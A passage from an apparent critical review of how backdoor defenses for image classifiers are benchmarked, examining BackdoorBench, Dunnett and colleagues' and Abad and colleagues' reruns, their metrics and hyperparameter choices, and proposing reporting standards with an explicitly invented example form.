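The 2022 edition combined eight attacks with nine defenses, five poisoning rates, four datasets and five networks. Wu and colleagues count 8,000 pairs, but 800 of these are runs with no defense, so 7,200 test a defense.

For the 2024 edition, Wu and colleagues implemented 20 attacks and 32 defenses. They describe evaluating 12 attacks against 16 defenses on four datasets and four networks, at five poisoning rates. The full grid would have 15,360 attack-defense pairs, but they report 11,492. Some combinations may be impossible, because ANP and two other pruning methods, EP and BNP, use batch normalization layers, which the two newest architectures normally lack. These combinations would account for only 1,440 of the 3,868 missing pairs. Anyone averaging the results should check the project's online leaderboard for missing pairs.

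Both editions use shared code to prepare the data, run the attack, apply the defense and score the result. This removes many accidental differences, but a shared training recipe can suit some networks better than others. In 2022, Wu and colleagues left out augmentation and other training tricks. On clean CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 reached 93.90% accuracy and EfficientNet-B3 only 64.69%. At least four of the eight attacks, including BadNets, failed to plant a backdoor in EfficientNet-B3 at a 5% poisoning rate, so a low ASR on those models after a defense cannot be used to judge the defense.

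The 2022 paper also gives two conflicting summaries of its results. Wu and colleagues plot CA against ASR for PreAct-ResNet18 at a 5% poisoning rate and conclude that most defenses mitigate the backdoor without much harm to clean accuracy. They base this on most points lying at a similar height, but height in that plot shows CA, so it doesn't support the claim about the backdoor. Later, they write that most defenses other than ANP failed to remove backdoors from PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19. The 2024 edition repeats the more favorable summary, with the same argument about height.

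In the 2024 edition, most defenses had much lower DER on Tiny ImageNet than on the three other datasets. Wu and colleagues conclude that future work should test larger datasets. That is sensible, but their result doesn't show which property of Tiny ImageNet causes the drop. It has twice as many classes and training images as CIFAR-100, and PreAct-ResNet18's clean accuracy before any attack is 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet and 70.97% on CIFAR-100. Image size is unlikely to explain the difference between these two datasets, because the benchmark lists both at 64×64 pixels.

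### Whether the repaired model gives the right answer

BackdoorBench reports both ASR and robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. A defense can lower ASR without raising robust accuracy, for example if a backdoored model that classified a triggered stop sign as a speed limit sign classifies it as a yield sign after the defense. The two metrics add up to at most 100%.

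Wu and colleagues treat the shortfall from 100% as a sign of how poorly a defense restores the right answers, and find that it grows with the number of classes. Part of this shortfall is the model's ordinary error rate. On Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 misclassifies about 42% of clean images, so even a perfect repair would fall about 42 points short.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, correct for this by dividing by the clean accuracy before the defense:

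accuracy reduction = (CA before − CA after) / CA before

recovery difference = (CA before − robust accuracy after) / CA before

Zero is ideal for both. On Tiny ImageNet, the recovery difference is zero if robust accuracy reaches the original 57.81% and 0.5 if it reaches only half of that, regardless of the ASR.

### Do newer defenses beat those from 2018?

Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 defenses that repair a model after training. They used eight attacks, four networks, three datasets and three poisoning rates (1%, 5% and 10%), which gives 288 attacked models if they trained one for each combination. They gave each defense 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class and repeated each test ten times with different clean images.

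They report 122,236 of the 138,240 experiments in a full grid. They ran Neural Cleanse only on CIFAR-10, the available I-BAU code didn't work on MobileNet, and CLP needs no clean images, so they couldn't vary how many it used. These exceptions roughly account for the difference.

Newer pruning methods were compared with fine-pruning, and newer fine-tuning methods with plain fine-tuning, using the median attack success rate, accuracy reduction and recovery difference over all settings.

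| Type of defense | Baseline | Better | About the same | Worse or mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pruning | Fine-pruning | None | ANP, BNP, CLP, NPD | AWM, RNP, MM-BD, Neural Cleanse |
| Fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM, SAU | NAD, PBE | FST, I-BAU |

AWM and RNP were meant to improve on ANP, but both did consistently worse. SAU finds image changes that mislead both the original model and the copy under repair, then trains the copy to resist them. The advantages of SAU and FT-SAM are in attack success rate (ASR) and recovery, but both lost more clean accuracy than plain fine-tuning. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that progress since 2018 has been smaller than most papers claim.

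FST had slightly lower ASR and lost slightly less clean accuracy than plain fine-tuning, but it recovered fewer correct answers. According to Dunnett and colleagues, of the defenses they surveyed, only SAU had been tested for recovery by its developers. Recovery matters to users, but including it in the comparison holds FST to a higher standard than its developers claimed to meet.

Medians can also hide how often a defense fails. Suppose one defense leaves an ASR of 2% in 60 of 100 tests and 95% in the other 40, while another always leaves 4%. The unreliable defense has the better median, 2% against 4%, but its mean ASR is 39%. In practice, fine-pruning, BNP and CLP all had low median ASR and a long tail of failures. Dunnett and colleagues show these tails in box plots. The plots don't show how often a newer defense succeeded on the models where fine-pruning failed, which would be more useful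 to a defender.

Weak attacks may have brought the medians closer together. Dunnett and colleagues dropped one attack, LIRA, because it performed poorly in early tests, but they kept EfficientNet-B3 and used BackdoorBench's default configurations. If BadNets, SSBA and WaNet failed on that network again, every defense would show a low ASR there. Dunnett and colleagues didn't adjust ASR for its value before the defense was applied.

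The number of experiments is also a poor guide to how well Dunnett and colleagues measured random variation. Their ten repeats varied the clean images, and they don't mention retraining the attacked models. The repeats measure how much the results depend on which clean images the defender has, but they don't capture variation between training seeds, which Tajalli and colleagues found to be large for WaNet.

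### Where the reruns disagree

Both Wu and colleagues and Dunnett and colleagues found Blended hard to remove, but their results on BadNets differed. Wu and colleagues found that most defenses removed it easily. In Dunnett and colleagues' tests, results varied widely for most defenses, with FT-SAM and SAU as exceptions. The amount of clean data may be one reason for the difference. Two images per class on CIFAR-10 is 20 images, whereas BackdoorBench gave the fine-tuning methods 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images. A fixed number per class also means more data on datasets with more classes, so 100 per class is 1,000 images on CIFAR-10 and 20,000 on Tiny ImageNet.

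Dunnett and colleagues found that the poisoning rate made little difference to most defenses, although FT-SAM did worse at lower rates. This seems to contradict the BackdoorBench curves and Min and colleagues' fine-tuning results. But Dunnett and colleagues tested nothing below 1%, and each of their box plots combines all attacks, networks, datasets and amounts of clean data. The BackdoorBench curves show each attack separately, on one network and one dataset. A strong effect under some conditions could disappear in the combined plots, especially if ASR rises with the poisoning rate for one attack and falls for another.

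### Whose code and whose settings?

Dunnett and colleagues took 11 of the 16 defenses from BackdoorBench, with its default configurations. They added the other five (AWM, RNP, MM-BD, FST and PBE) using the original authors' code and the settings given in each paper, or the code's settings where a paper gave none. None of these five beat its baseline.

The two winners, FT-SAM and SAU, were both already in BackdoorBench, and members of the BackdoorBench team helped develop both. Their developers knew the attack code and could get the defenses working well on it, an advantage that outside developers don't have. This can't fully explain the wins, though, because NPD comes from the same team and didn't beat fine-pruning. Rerunning FT-SAM and SAU on TrojanZoo's attacks would be a good way to test the explanation.

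Default settings rule out tuning on the attack in the rerun itself, which makes them a fair choice for a defender who doesn't know the attack. But a default can differ from what the original authors used under the same or similar conditions:

| Defense and condition | Original authors' value | Dunnett and colleagues' value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLP on Tiny ImageNet | u = 5 | u = 3 |
| ANP on a MobileNet | ε = 0.2 (MobileNet-V2) | ε = 0.4 (MobileNetV3-Large) |
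| FST on GTSRB | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |

A lower u makes CLP prune more channels, which could have contributed to the large variation in its accuracy loss. Dunnett and colleagues kept ANP's ε at 0.4 on a later MobileNet, although ANP had failed to converge at that value when Wu and Wang tested it on MobileNet-V2. ANP's median ASR rose noticeably on the later model. In the rerun, FST's penalty on GTSRB was ten times weaker than in the original tests, unless one of the two papers misprints the value. These differences don't prove that the rerun was unfair to any defense. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, generally recommend a u between 3 and 4. But the differences are good reason to ask for a rerun of all three defenses at their published values.

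The supplement lists SAU's three weights as 1, 0 and 1. In Dunnett and colleagues' equation for SAU, the second weight controls a term that makes the two models agree on the same wrong class. They credit this agreement for much of SAU's success, but a weight of zero would remove the term. The code may number the weights differently from the equation, so it isn't clear which part of SAU they disabled, if any.

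The choice of which defenses to test probably makes defenses look more stable than they are. Wu and colleagues left out methods that have too many hyperparameters or give erratic results, and still found that several of the remaining defenses are sensitive to settings. Dunnett and colleagues reused most of that selection. They also undercount hyperparameters, because they include only the settings they write as λ, such as loss weights or the multiplier in CLP's pruning threshold. They count none for FT-SAM, although its limit on how far it perturbs the network's weights is a hyperparameter, and one for ANP, leaving out ε and the mask threshold.

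A benchmark could instead use a different setting for each network and dataset, since a defender knows both. The organizers would have to take those settings from the original papers or fix them before measuring attack success rate. Letting authors suggest new values after seeing a bad result would reintroduce attack-aware tuning.

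## Fifteen defenses rerun at their default settings

Dunnett and colleagues used default configurations for most of the defenses they compared. In the experimental half of their paper, Abad and colleagues ran the official code of every defense at its default settings, without tuning anything, often on datasets and networks that its authors had not tried.

### What they ran

- **Datasets:** MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K.
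- **Architectures:** three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16).
- **Attacks:** BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and the clean-label attack Narcissus.
- **Poisoning rates:** 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of the whole training set, plus 0% to see what a defense does to a model without a backdoor.

Narcissus was tested at fewer poisoning rates because it can alter only images of the target class, and on CIFAR-100 a 1% rate already uses all of them. On ImageNet-1K, Narcissus and AdvDoor had attack success rates below 2% even without a defense, which leaves three usable attacks there.

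The paper reports 16 defenses in its abstract but 15 in its text, and its list of selected defenses has 16 entries. Three of these (Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN) appear only in the case study on detection, so the results for attack success rate and clean accuracy cover the other 13.

The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time, an average of about an hour and a half each. The whole study, including failed runs and preparation, used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer.

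### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-100

NAD and PDB did best on the smaller datasets. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* describes PDB as planting a defensive backdoor during training to override the attacker's. On MNIST, PDB kept CA at about 99% with an average ASR below 10%. On CIFAR-100, NAD had an average ASR of about 25% on the convolutional networks, with CA between the mid-60s and the mid-70s.

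The table gives averages over attacks and architectures, in percent. "Stage" is when the defense acts relative to training.

| Defense | Stage | CIFAR-100, no attack: CA | CIFAR-100, 1% poisoned: ASR / CA | ImageNet-1K, 1% poisoned: ASR / CA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAD | After | 68.3 | 33.2 / 64.5 | 50.0 / 0.1 |
| PDB | During | 71.6 | 36.7 / 64.8 | timed out |
| Trap and Replace | During | 55.3 | 18.1 / 55.2 | 2.9 / 14.6 |
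| I-BAU | After | 39.6 | 24.6 / 40.2 | 0.9 / 2.1 |
| CBD | During | 44.1 | 46.0 / 59.9 | 27.8 / 32.7 |
| Spectral Signatures | During | 69.1 | 63.5 / 57.9 | 84.6 / 16.0 |
| Incompatibility Clustering | Before | 69.2 | 65.7 / 68.5 | timed out |
| AIBD | After | 3.6 | 0.1 / 2.9 | timed out |
| Meta-Sift | Before | 12.6 | 22.7 / 12.3 | 0.2 / 70.8 |
| BadExpert | After | 82.4 | 73.9 / 82.1 | 57.3 / 76.8 |

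Without an attack or a defense, the four networks averaged 79.9% CA on CIFAR-100. PDB therefore lowered accuracy by about eight points on models that had no backdoor, and NAD lowered it by almost 12. AIBD achieved its low ASR by ruining the model's accuracy.

NAD's ASR of 33% is an average over attacks with very different results. NAD and PDB reduced ASR to 1% or less for simple patches and overlays, while Narcissus largely survived. A defense that left three attacks at 1% and two at 80% would also average 33%, though none of the five would be near that figure. The set of attacks in the average also changes with the poisoning rate. NAD's average ASR fell from 33.2% at 1% poisoning to 20.5% at 5%, but the 5% average excludes Narcissus, so NAD may not have become any better at removing the other attacks.

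Some defenses failed on BadNets, the easiest attack. Incompatibility Clustering, which filters the data before training, left it with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. Other defenses worked on some networks but not others. Trap and Replace, which steers the backdoor into a small part of the network and then replaces that part, reduced the ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on ViT-B/16. Abad and colleagues take this as a sign of tuning for convolutional networks. But their ViT-B/16 had a CA of 91% on CIFAR-100, far above the other networks, which suggests that it started from pretrained weights. If the convolutional networks didn't, the comparison varies both architecture and pretraining.

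BadExpert's figures need a different reading because it screens inputs and leaves the model unchanged. It can't make the model more accurate, yet its CA of 82.4% is higher than the undefended average, probably because the figure covers only the inputs it let through. If ASR is also calculated this way, a filter that stopped 950 of 1,000 triggered inputs could still score 100%, as long as the backdoor worked on the other 50. By the usual definition, its ASR would be 5%.

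### The collapse on ImageNet-1K

PDB, AIBD and Incompatibility Clustering didn't finish within ten hours on ImageNet-1K. Some runs on that dataset failed because they needed more than 300 GB of memory. Abad and colleagues leave a table cell empty when a defense failed in that configuration, so each average covers only the runs that finished, and different averages can cover different sets of runs.

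PDB, one of the two best defenses on the smaller datasets, exceeded the time limit on ImageNet-1K, so these runs don't show how well it would have worked there with more time or faster hardware.

Most of the defenses that finished either left the backdoor working or ruined the model. NAD and Reback, which acts during training, both ended with a CA of 0.1%. A network that puts every image in the same class gets exactly that score, since one test image in a thousand belongs to that class. Its ASR is 100% if the class is the target and 0% if it isn't. The published averages fit a mix of these two outcomes. NAD's ASR is 50% at most rates and 42.9% (three in seven) at one, while Reback's values include 57.1% (four in seven) and 62.5% (five in eight).

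These numbers are not evidence about backdoors. NAD's ASR was 50% even at a poisoning rate of zero, when there was no backdoor to activate. Many ruined models also ended up predicting the target class, which is odd because this should happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. A numerical failure could explain it. When a network's outputs stop being valid numbers, common software returns the first class on the list, which researchers often use as the target.

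ABL's clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K also fell, from 69.7% with no attack to 0.2% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. On CIFAR-100 with no attack, its clean accuracy matched the undefended average of 79.9% to one decimal place. The unlearning step may not have run when there was no attack, in which case the no-attack figures don't measure ABL's side effects.

The datasets also differ in a way that the common poisoning rates hide. If a dirty-label attacker picks images at random and relabels them, then with K equal classes and a poisoning rate r, the poisoned share of the images with the target label is

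r / (r + (1 − r)/K)

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the poisoned share of the target class rises from about 50% on CIFAR-100 to 91% on ImageNet-1K. Even at 0.5%, the lowest rate tested, it is 83% on ImageNet-1K. Defenses such as Spectral Signatures assume that poisoned images are a minority within each class, and this assumption failed in every ImageNet-1K run that contained an attack. The collapse therefore can't be attributed to image size or the number of images alone. Choosing poisoning rates that give the same poisoned share of the target class on each dataset would separate these effects.

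### Why did Meta-Sift survive?

Meta-Sift was the only defense with a near-zero ASR and a high CA on ImageNet-1K, and it achieved both on all four architectures. But its CA was only about 12% on CIFAR-100, a smaller and much easier dataset, so the ImageNet-1K result probably doesn't show that the defense scales.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, proposed the method for a narrower job. Many defenses need a small set of clean images, and a defender whose data all come from untrusted sources has none. Meta-Sift picks such a set out of the poisoned data:

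1. It looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other. Altered images or labels should make this happen when the first part is clean.
2. Since trying every split is impossible, it trains a small network to give each example a weight between 0 and 1.
3. It repeats the training with several seeds and combines the weights, which reduces the influence of chance.
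4. It selects the same number of high-weight examples from each class.

Meta-Sift outputs a set of selected images, which another defense has to use. Any CA or ASR reported for Meta-Sift therefore depends on what someone trained on those images, and how. Abad and colleagues don't explain this step.

Training a new network on a small subset would explain the 12% on CIFAR-100 but not the 70.8% on ImageNet-1K, because a few images per class are far too few to learn a thousand classes from scratch. Fine-tuning a network pretrained on ImageNet-1K could produce that CA, which is almost the same as the 70.9% average for attacked models without a defense. If the pretrained weights were clean, this would also explain the near-zero ASR, since a small subset might not be enough to plant a backdoor.

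The high poisoned share makes this explanation more plausible. At a poisoning rate of 20% on ImageNet-1K, 99.6% of the images with the target label would be poisoned, and Meta-Sift would have to find its quota of clean images in the remaining 0.4%. On CIFAR-100, where the share is 96% at the same rate, the ASR under Meta-Sift rose to 68.3%, so the selected subset very probably contained poisoned images. Selection is harder on ImageNet-1K, but the ASR there was only 1.4%. Running the same training step on randomly chosen ImageNet-1K images would show how much Meta-Sift contributed.

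### A consistency score that rewards useless defenses

To measure how well a default setting carries over to other datasets, Abad and colleagues introduce the Mean Absolute Difference Score, or MADS. For each experiment, such as BadNets on ResNet-18 at 1%, they take the ASR on every dataset and compute the average distance from the mean:

(1/|D|) · Σ |ASR on dataset i − mean ASR|

where |D| is the number of datasets. The MADS of a defense is the average of this value over all experiments, and a low score means that ASR is similar across datasets.

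Suppose a defense leaves an ASR of 2% on MNIST, 10% on CIFAR-100 and 30% on ImageNet-1K. The mean is 14%, the distances from the mean are 12, 4 and 16 points, and the score is the average distance, 10.7. A defense that leaves an ASR of 95% on all three datasets scores 0, and so does one that ruins every model and leaves an ASR of 0%. With three datasets, the worst possible score is 44.4, which a defense gets if it works perfectly on two and not at all on the third, or perfectly on one and not at all on the other two.

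Three defenses scored close to zero: Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB. Abad and colleagues themselves point out the problem. They write that the first two had reduced CA on ImageNet-1K to zero or nearly so, and that PDB had failed there completely. (The 14.6% average for Trap and Replace isn't near zero, but it could combine three ruined networks with one at about 58%.)

PDB's score has a further weakness, because PDB timed out on ImageNet-1K, the hardest dataset, and has no result to include. If Abad and colleagues averaged over the available datasets, this omission improved PDB's score by lowering it. For example, a defense with an ASR of 10% on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-100 scores 5, and adding an ImageNet-1K result of 90% would raise its score to 33.3.

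MADS also depends on how well the attack itself carries over. Applied to the published averages for ResNet-18 models with no defense, the formula gives the following:

| Attack | ASR on MNIST (%) | ASR on CIFAR-100 (%) | ASR on ImageNet-1K (%) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 99.9 | 97.4 | 79.7 | 8.4 |
| AdvDoor | 5.9 | 99.2 | 0.02 | 42.8 |

With no defense applied, BadNets gets a better score than the useful defense in the first example, while AdvDoor gets almost the worst score possible. No defense caused this variation, so the score is informative only alongside the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the defense and the clean accuracy (CA).

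### Ten runs of one experiment

Most of the paper's conclusions are based on averages over different conditions rather than repeated runs of the same one. The exception is a test in which Abad and colleagues ran ten trials of BadNets on CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-18 and 0.5% poisoning. Clean accuracy mostly stayed stable, but attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defenses.

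The attack could account for part of the fluctuation, but it can't by itself produce frequent swings between, say, 5% and 90%. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the attacker alters only 250 images, and Wu and colleagues found that the random choice of images matters more when the rate is low. Without a defense, however, BadNets' ASR averaged 97.4% on this network and dataset. If that average gives equal weight to the four poisoning rates, ASR at 0.5% must have been at least 89.6%, because ASR at the other three rates can't exceed 100%.

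It can still contribute indirectly. Two backdoored models with the same ASR may respond differently to the same defense, as the two sunglasses networks did under fine-pruning. ABL has a separate problem at this rate, because at least half of the 500 images it isolates by default are necessarily clean.

Abad and colleagues don't say which random choices changed from trial to trial. These could include which images the attacker poisons, the initial weights, the order of the training data, the clean images given to the defender, and random steps within the defense. They also don't describe a matching set of ten undefended models, which would show how much the attack's results vary without a defense.

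Repeating a defense that repairs a finished model on several attacked models would show whether its results vary because of the models or the defense itself. If three runs on one model leave ASRs of 3%, 4% and 5%, and three runs on another leave 80%, 82% and 85%, the difference comes from the attacked models. If the runs on each model instead leave 3%, 40% and 85%, the defense is unstable. A defense that acts during training has no finished model to reuse, so researchers would have to change one seed at a time. Zeng and colleagues similarly controlled a seed when they tested how well people spot poisoned images. They built 16 datasets with different attacks but used the same seed to choose the poisoned images, so that differences between attacks didn't depend on which images were altered.

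A large spread makes selective reporting easy, even by accident. Consider an invented defense that removes a backdoor in 30% of runs, leaving an ASR of 2%, and fails in the other 70%, leaving 90%. Its mean ASR is 63.6%. An author who runs it once has a 30% chance of publishing 2%. An author who runs it ten times and keeps the best result publishes 2% with a probability of

1 − 0.7^10 = 97%

The published number would be a real measurement in both cases. Reporting the mean and standard deviation is much better, but readers can't tell from "64% ± 40%" that the defense either works or fails, with nothing in between. Listing the ten values would show this and would fit in one line of a table.

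Ten runs can also miss rare failures. A defense that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of passing all ten. But running every successful experiment in this study ten times would have taken more than 1,700 days.

The ten trials also give reason for caution about the rest of the results. CBD had a CA of 44.1% on clean CIFAR-100 data and 59.9% with 1% of the data poisoned. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved the model by 16 points. The gap is more likely due to chance or to each average covering a different set of runs, and small differences between the other defenses deserve the same caution.

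### Are default settings a fair test?

Abad and colleagues call default settings the only fair and realistic option. Defaults rule out attack-aware tuning, and because no defense is tuned, a researcher who knows one method well can't favor it. Many users will also run the defaults when they download the code.

Default settings may not give each method a fair chance on ImageNet-1K. Researchers usually choose their defaults on CIFAR-10, and some change them for other datasets, as the FST and CLP papers did for Tiny ImageNet. A defender could make such a change without knowing the attack. Keeping the CIFAR-10 value tests a configuration that the developers didn't use. Abad and colleagues accept that using the defaults probably led them to underestimate several defenses.

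At its default settings, NAD reduced the model's accuracy to 0.1%. Schneider and colleagues used milder settings tuned on ImageNet-1K, and in their tests NAD lowered CA by no more than two points but left ASR at about 95%. Better tuning would therefore probably have preserved accuracy on that dataset. It is unclear whether it would also have stopped BadNets, because the attack in those tests had a thousand target classes and was unusually demanding.

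Anyone who ran NAD and got a CA of 0.1% would lower the learning rate or β and try again, using only clean images, so such failures mostly reflect the rule against tuning. When CA stays high and the backdoor survives, as with Incompatibility Clustering on CIFAR-100, the defender has no reason to change anything. Those results are more serious evidence against a defense, because tuning on clean accuracy wouldn't have prevented them.

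The study also lacks a control because it leaves out CIFAR-10, the dataset on which most of these defenses have published results. A few CIFAR-10 runs at default settings would have shown whether each defense still matched its published results after Abad and colleagues adapted it to their framework. Without those runs, a poor result on CIFAR-100 could mean that the default settings don't transfer to the new dataset, that the method itself doesn't, or that something went wrong in the adaptation.

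## Proposed reporting standards and what they would have caught

Abad and colleagues use their survey and reruns to support eleven recommendations and a short list of guidelines for testing backdoor defenses. Researchers have proposed similar rules for machine learning and computer security in general, and some conferences enforce their own. Most of these rules cover what authors should test or release. Because few cover how to choose a defense's settings, authors can follow most of them and still tune a defense using knowledge of the attack.

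### Proposals from researchers

Abad and colleagues want every defense paper to come with source code. They ask authors to test on varied datasets, network families and attacks, which they consider more important than testing on more of the same kind. They also want authors to report run time with and without the defense on the same hardware, the defense's effect on a model with no backdoor, and the spread of results over repeated experiments.

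Two of the guidelines cover comparisons. Authors who tune defenses should put the same effort into tuning each one. The field should also keep a public list of baseline results, which every new paper would have to report. Abad and colleagues accept that this works only if researchers agree it is necessary, since someone has to maintain the list.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, describe ten common pitfalls, at least three of which apply here:

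- Biased parameter selection means that the final settings depend indirectly on the test data, for example because a researcher calibrated a threshold on them.
- An inappropriate baseline is a missing or overly narrow comparison with existing methods. Arp and colleagues recommend including simple methods, and in one of their tests a linear classifier found vulnerable code better than a published neural network did.
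- The base rate fallacy is to ignore how rare attacks are when judging a detector's false alarms.

"Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security" looked for common machine learning pitfalls in 30 papers from the four main security conferences and found at least three in every paper. The papers covered topics such as malware and network intrusion, so the result doesn't carry over directly to backdoor defenses. If a paper didn't describe its tuning, the reviewers often couldn't tell whether its parameter selection was biased and marked it as unclear. In a follow-up survey answered by 49 of 135 authors, 62% said that biased parameter selection was easy to avoid.

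### What conferences require in 2026

NeurIPS authors complete a checklist in which they state whether the paper gives its training details, including hyperparameters and how they chose them, and whether it reports error bars, for example over several seeds. They may answer "no" if they give a good reason. Under the instructions reproduced in *paper information checklist*, one acceptable reason for omitting error bars is that they would take too much computation. Reviewers see the answers, which are published with the paper.

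Among security conferences, USENIX Security has the strictest rules for artifacts, meaning the code, data, models and other material behind a paper. Its 2026 rules require authors to share their artifacts with reviewers at submission or explain why they can't. Papers that withhold artifacts without a satisfactory reason face rejection. After provisional acceptance, a committee checks that the promised artifacts are public and match the submitted ones. USENIX doesn't accept GitHub for the public copies and recommends Zenodo, a permanent archive.

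This check covers only availability. Authors can also ask the committee to test whether the artifacts work and reproduce the results. The whole process is more voluntary at the other conferences. IEEE S&P 2026 "strongly encouraged" authors to share artifacts for accepted papers, and NDSS left the decision to authors. The sample paper for CCS 2026 has an appendix headed "Open Science".

### Which rule would have exposed which case

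| Rule | Proposed or enforced by | What authors have to do | Case it would probably have exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released code | Proposed by Abad and colleagues, enforced by USENIX | Publish the code | MNTD's cut-off, which the code sets from the test models' scores |
| Varied test suite | Abad and colleagues | Vary datasets, network families and attacks | Neural Cleanse, which failed on pure vision transformers |
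| Varied attack training | Veldanda and Garg | Train the attacked models in several ways | Fine-pruning, which left a retrained sunglasses backdoor with 96% ASR |
| Run time | Abad and colleagues | Time the defense against a run without it | PDB, which timed out on ImageNet-1K |
| No-attack results | Abad and colleagues | Apply the defense to clean models | AIBD, which left clean CIFAR-100 models with 3.6% CA |
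| Repeated runs | Proposed by Abad and colleagues, on the NeurIPS checklist | Report the spread | ABL, which isolated poisoned images unreliably across seeds |
| Training details | On the NeurIPS checklist | Give hyperparameters and explain the choice | FST's α, 200 times larger on CIFAR-10 than on Tiny ImageNet |
| Separate tuning data | Arp and colleagues | Choose settings without the test data | NAD, which used a different β for each attack |
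| Equal tuning effort | Abad and colleagues | Tune every defense equally | The CLP paper, which tuned the baselines more than CLP |
| Suitable baselines | Arp and colleagues | Include simple and existing methods | Newer pruning defenses that did no better than fine-pruning |
| Public baseline list | Abad and colleagues | Report shared reference results | Fine-pruning's ASR against BadNets, 99.73% in one paper and 5.34% in another |
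| Base rates | Arp and colleagues | Relate false alarms to how rare attacks are | Neural Cleanse's cut-off of 2 |
| Reproduction check | Optional at USENIX and other security conferences | Let evaluators rerun the code | The FST paper's average of 54.46% for I-BAU, which should be 21.3% |

Some of these rules require only an extra sentence, while others require new experiments. Min and colleagues could have explained how they chose α in a line or two. But more description could not have revealed that fine-pruning fails on the second sunglasses network, because nobody had trained that network yet.

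The rule on varied test suites covers datasets, models, attacks and baseline defenses, but not poisoning rates or training recipes. Authors could follow it fully while testing only at a 10% poisoning rate, and miss that plain fine-tuning leaves BadNets almost intact at 1%. Veldanda and Garg's advice to explore a broad range of attack hyperparameters comes closer to covering these settings.

They also set a useful example by marking, in their own results, each defense they gave information that a real defender would lack. Neural Cleanse brought ASR below 20% on three of their nine backdoored networks, but for two of those three they had given it the target label. Without the mark, a reader would count three ordinary successes. Tran and colleagues could have used the same mark for Spectral Signatures, which seems to have received the exact number of poisoned images.

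### Why released code doesn't reveal tuning

Suppose two groups publish the same pruning defense with a threshold of 0.35 and a fixed seed. The first group chose 0.35 because it gave the strongest pruning that lowered clean accuracy by at most two points. The second tried 20 thresholds and kept the one with the lowest ASR. Both repositories contain the same code and threshold, and running either one gives an ASR of 3%, but a defender could follow only the first group's rule for choosing the threshold.

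A fixed seed doesn't help, since the second group could have tried 20 seeds as well. A badge for reproduced results doesn't help either, because evaluators would run the script and correctly confirm the 3%. USENIX freezes the files three days after the submission deadline for its 2027 conference, which stops authors from changing a setting during review but doesn't limit what they try beforehand.

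Code reveals tuning when the program includes the selection step. Qiu and colleagues found from the code that MNTD's threshold came from the test models. In other cases the evidence was in the papers. Li and colleagues reported that β differed between attacks, and Min and colleagues reported the range of thresholds they tried for ANP. Authors who are less open about their tuning look better, which discourages disclosure.

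Releasing the full hyperparameter search would help more than releasing the final script. If authors publish CA and ASR for every setting they tried, readers can apply their own selection rule. Wu and Wang's table of eight ANP runs made this possible, and it showed that a defender who relied on clean accuracy would have picked one of the worst settings. Authors can still omit early experiments, and readers would have no way to tell.

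Arp and colleagues consider biased parameter selection easier to fix than other kinds of data leakage, because a separate validation set is enough. Backdoor defenses need different attacks as well as different images for tuning and testing, because a setting tuned on BadNets is still fitted to BadNets when the test images are new.

### A reporting form for one result

The form below combines these rules and adds items specific to backdoor experiments, such as the fraction of the target class that is poisoned and which attacks were held out. The defense and all the numbers are invented.

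| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Pruning removes dirty-label backdoors from ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning rate |
| Poisoned images | 490 of 49,000, which is 1% of the whole training set and about 9% of the images with the target label |
| Attacked models | Five per attack, trained from random weights for 100 epochs with SGD: learning rate 0.1, momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0005, batches of 128, random crops and flips |
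| What the seed changes | Choice of poisoned images, initial weights, data order |
| Defender's data | 1,000 clean images kept out of training, 500 for pruning and 500 for choosing the threshold |
| Settings tried | Thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 |
| Rule that chose the setting | Lowest mean ASR on the BadNets models, among thresholds that cost at most two points of CA |
| Data the rule saw | The 500 selection images, with and without the BadNets patch |
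| Attacks held out | Blended and WaNet |
| Chosen setting | 0.3, fixed before any test on the held-out attacks |
| BadNets, ASR (%) | Before: 100 on all five models. After: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| Blended, ASR (%) | Before: 97, 98, 98, 99, 99. After: 4, 7, 74, 6, 9 |
| WaNet, ASR (%) | Before: 71, 88, 93, 97, 99. After: 2, 3, 3, 5, 7 |
| Mean CA, attacked models (%) | 93.8 before, 92.3 after |
| Mean CA, five clean models (%) | 94.0 before, 92.5 after |
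| Baselines | Plain fine-tuning and fine-pruning, with five settings each and the same data and selection rule. Mean ASR on held-out attacks: 41% and 15% |
| Run time | 6 minutes per model, compared with 50 minutes to train it on the same GPU |
| Not tested | Adaptive attackers, clean-label attacks, other poisoning rates, networks and datasets |
| Archive | Code, all 20 models, CA and ASR for every setting tried |

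A typical paper might average the three attacks and report an ASR of 8.6%. The ASR is 1.8% on BadNets, the attack used for tuning, and averages 12% on the two held-out attacks.

The individual values matter too, because nine of the ten held-out models ended up below 10% but one stayed at 74%. That one model adds 7.4 points to the mean, more than twice the defense's lead over fine-pruning, so another set of seeds could easily reverse the ranking. The claim in the first row is also too strong. It would be accurate to say that the defense "removed the backdoor from nine of ten models with held-out attacks."

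The form wouldn't catch everything, because it doesn't require authors to test a second training recipe and it relies on them to list every setting they tried. But the "not tested" row at least stops readers from assuming that a result covers conditions nobody examined.

### Who pays for the extra runs?

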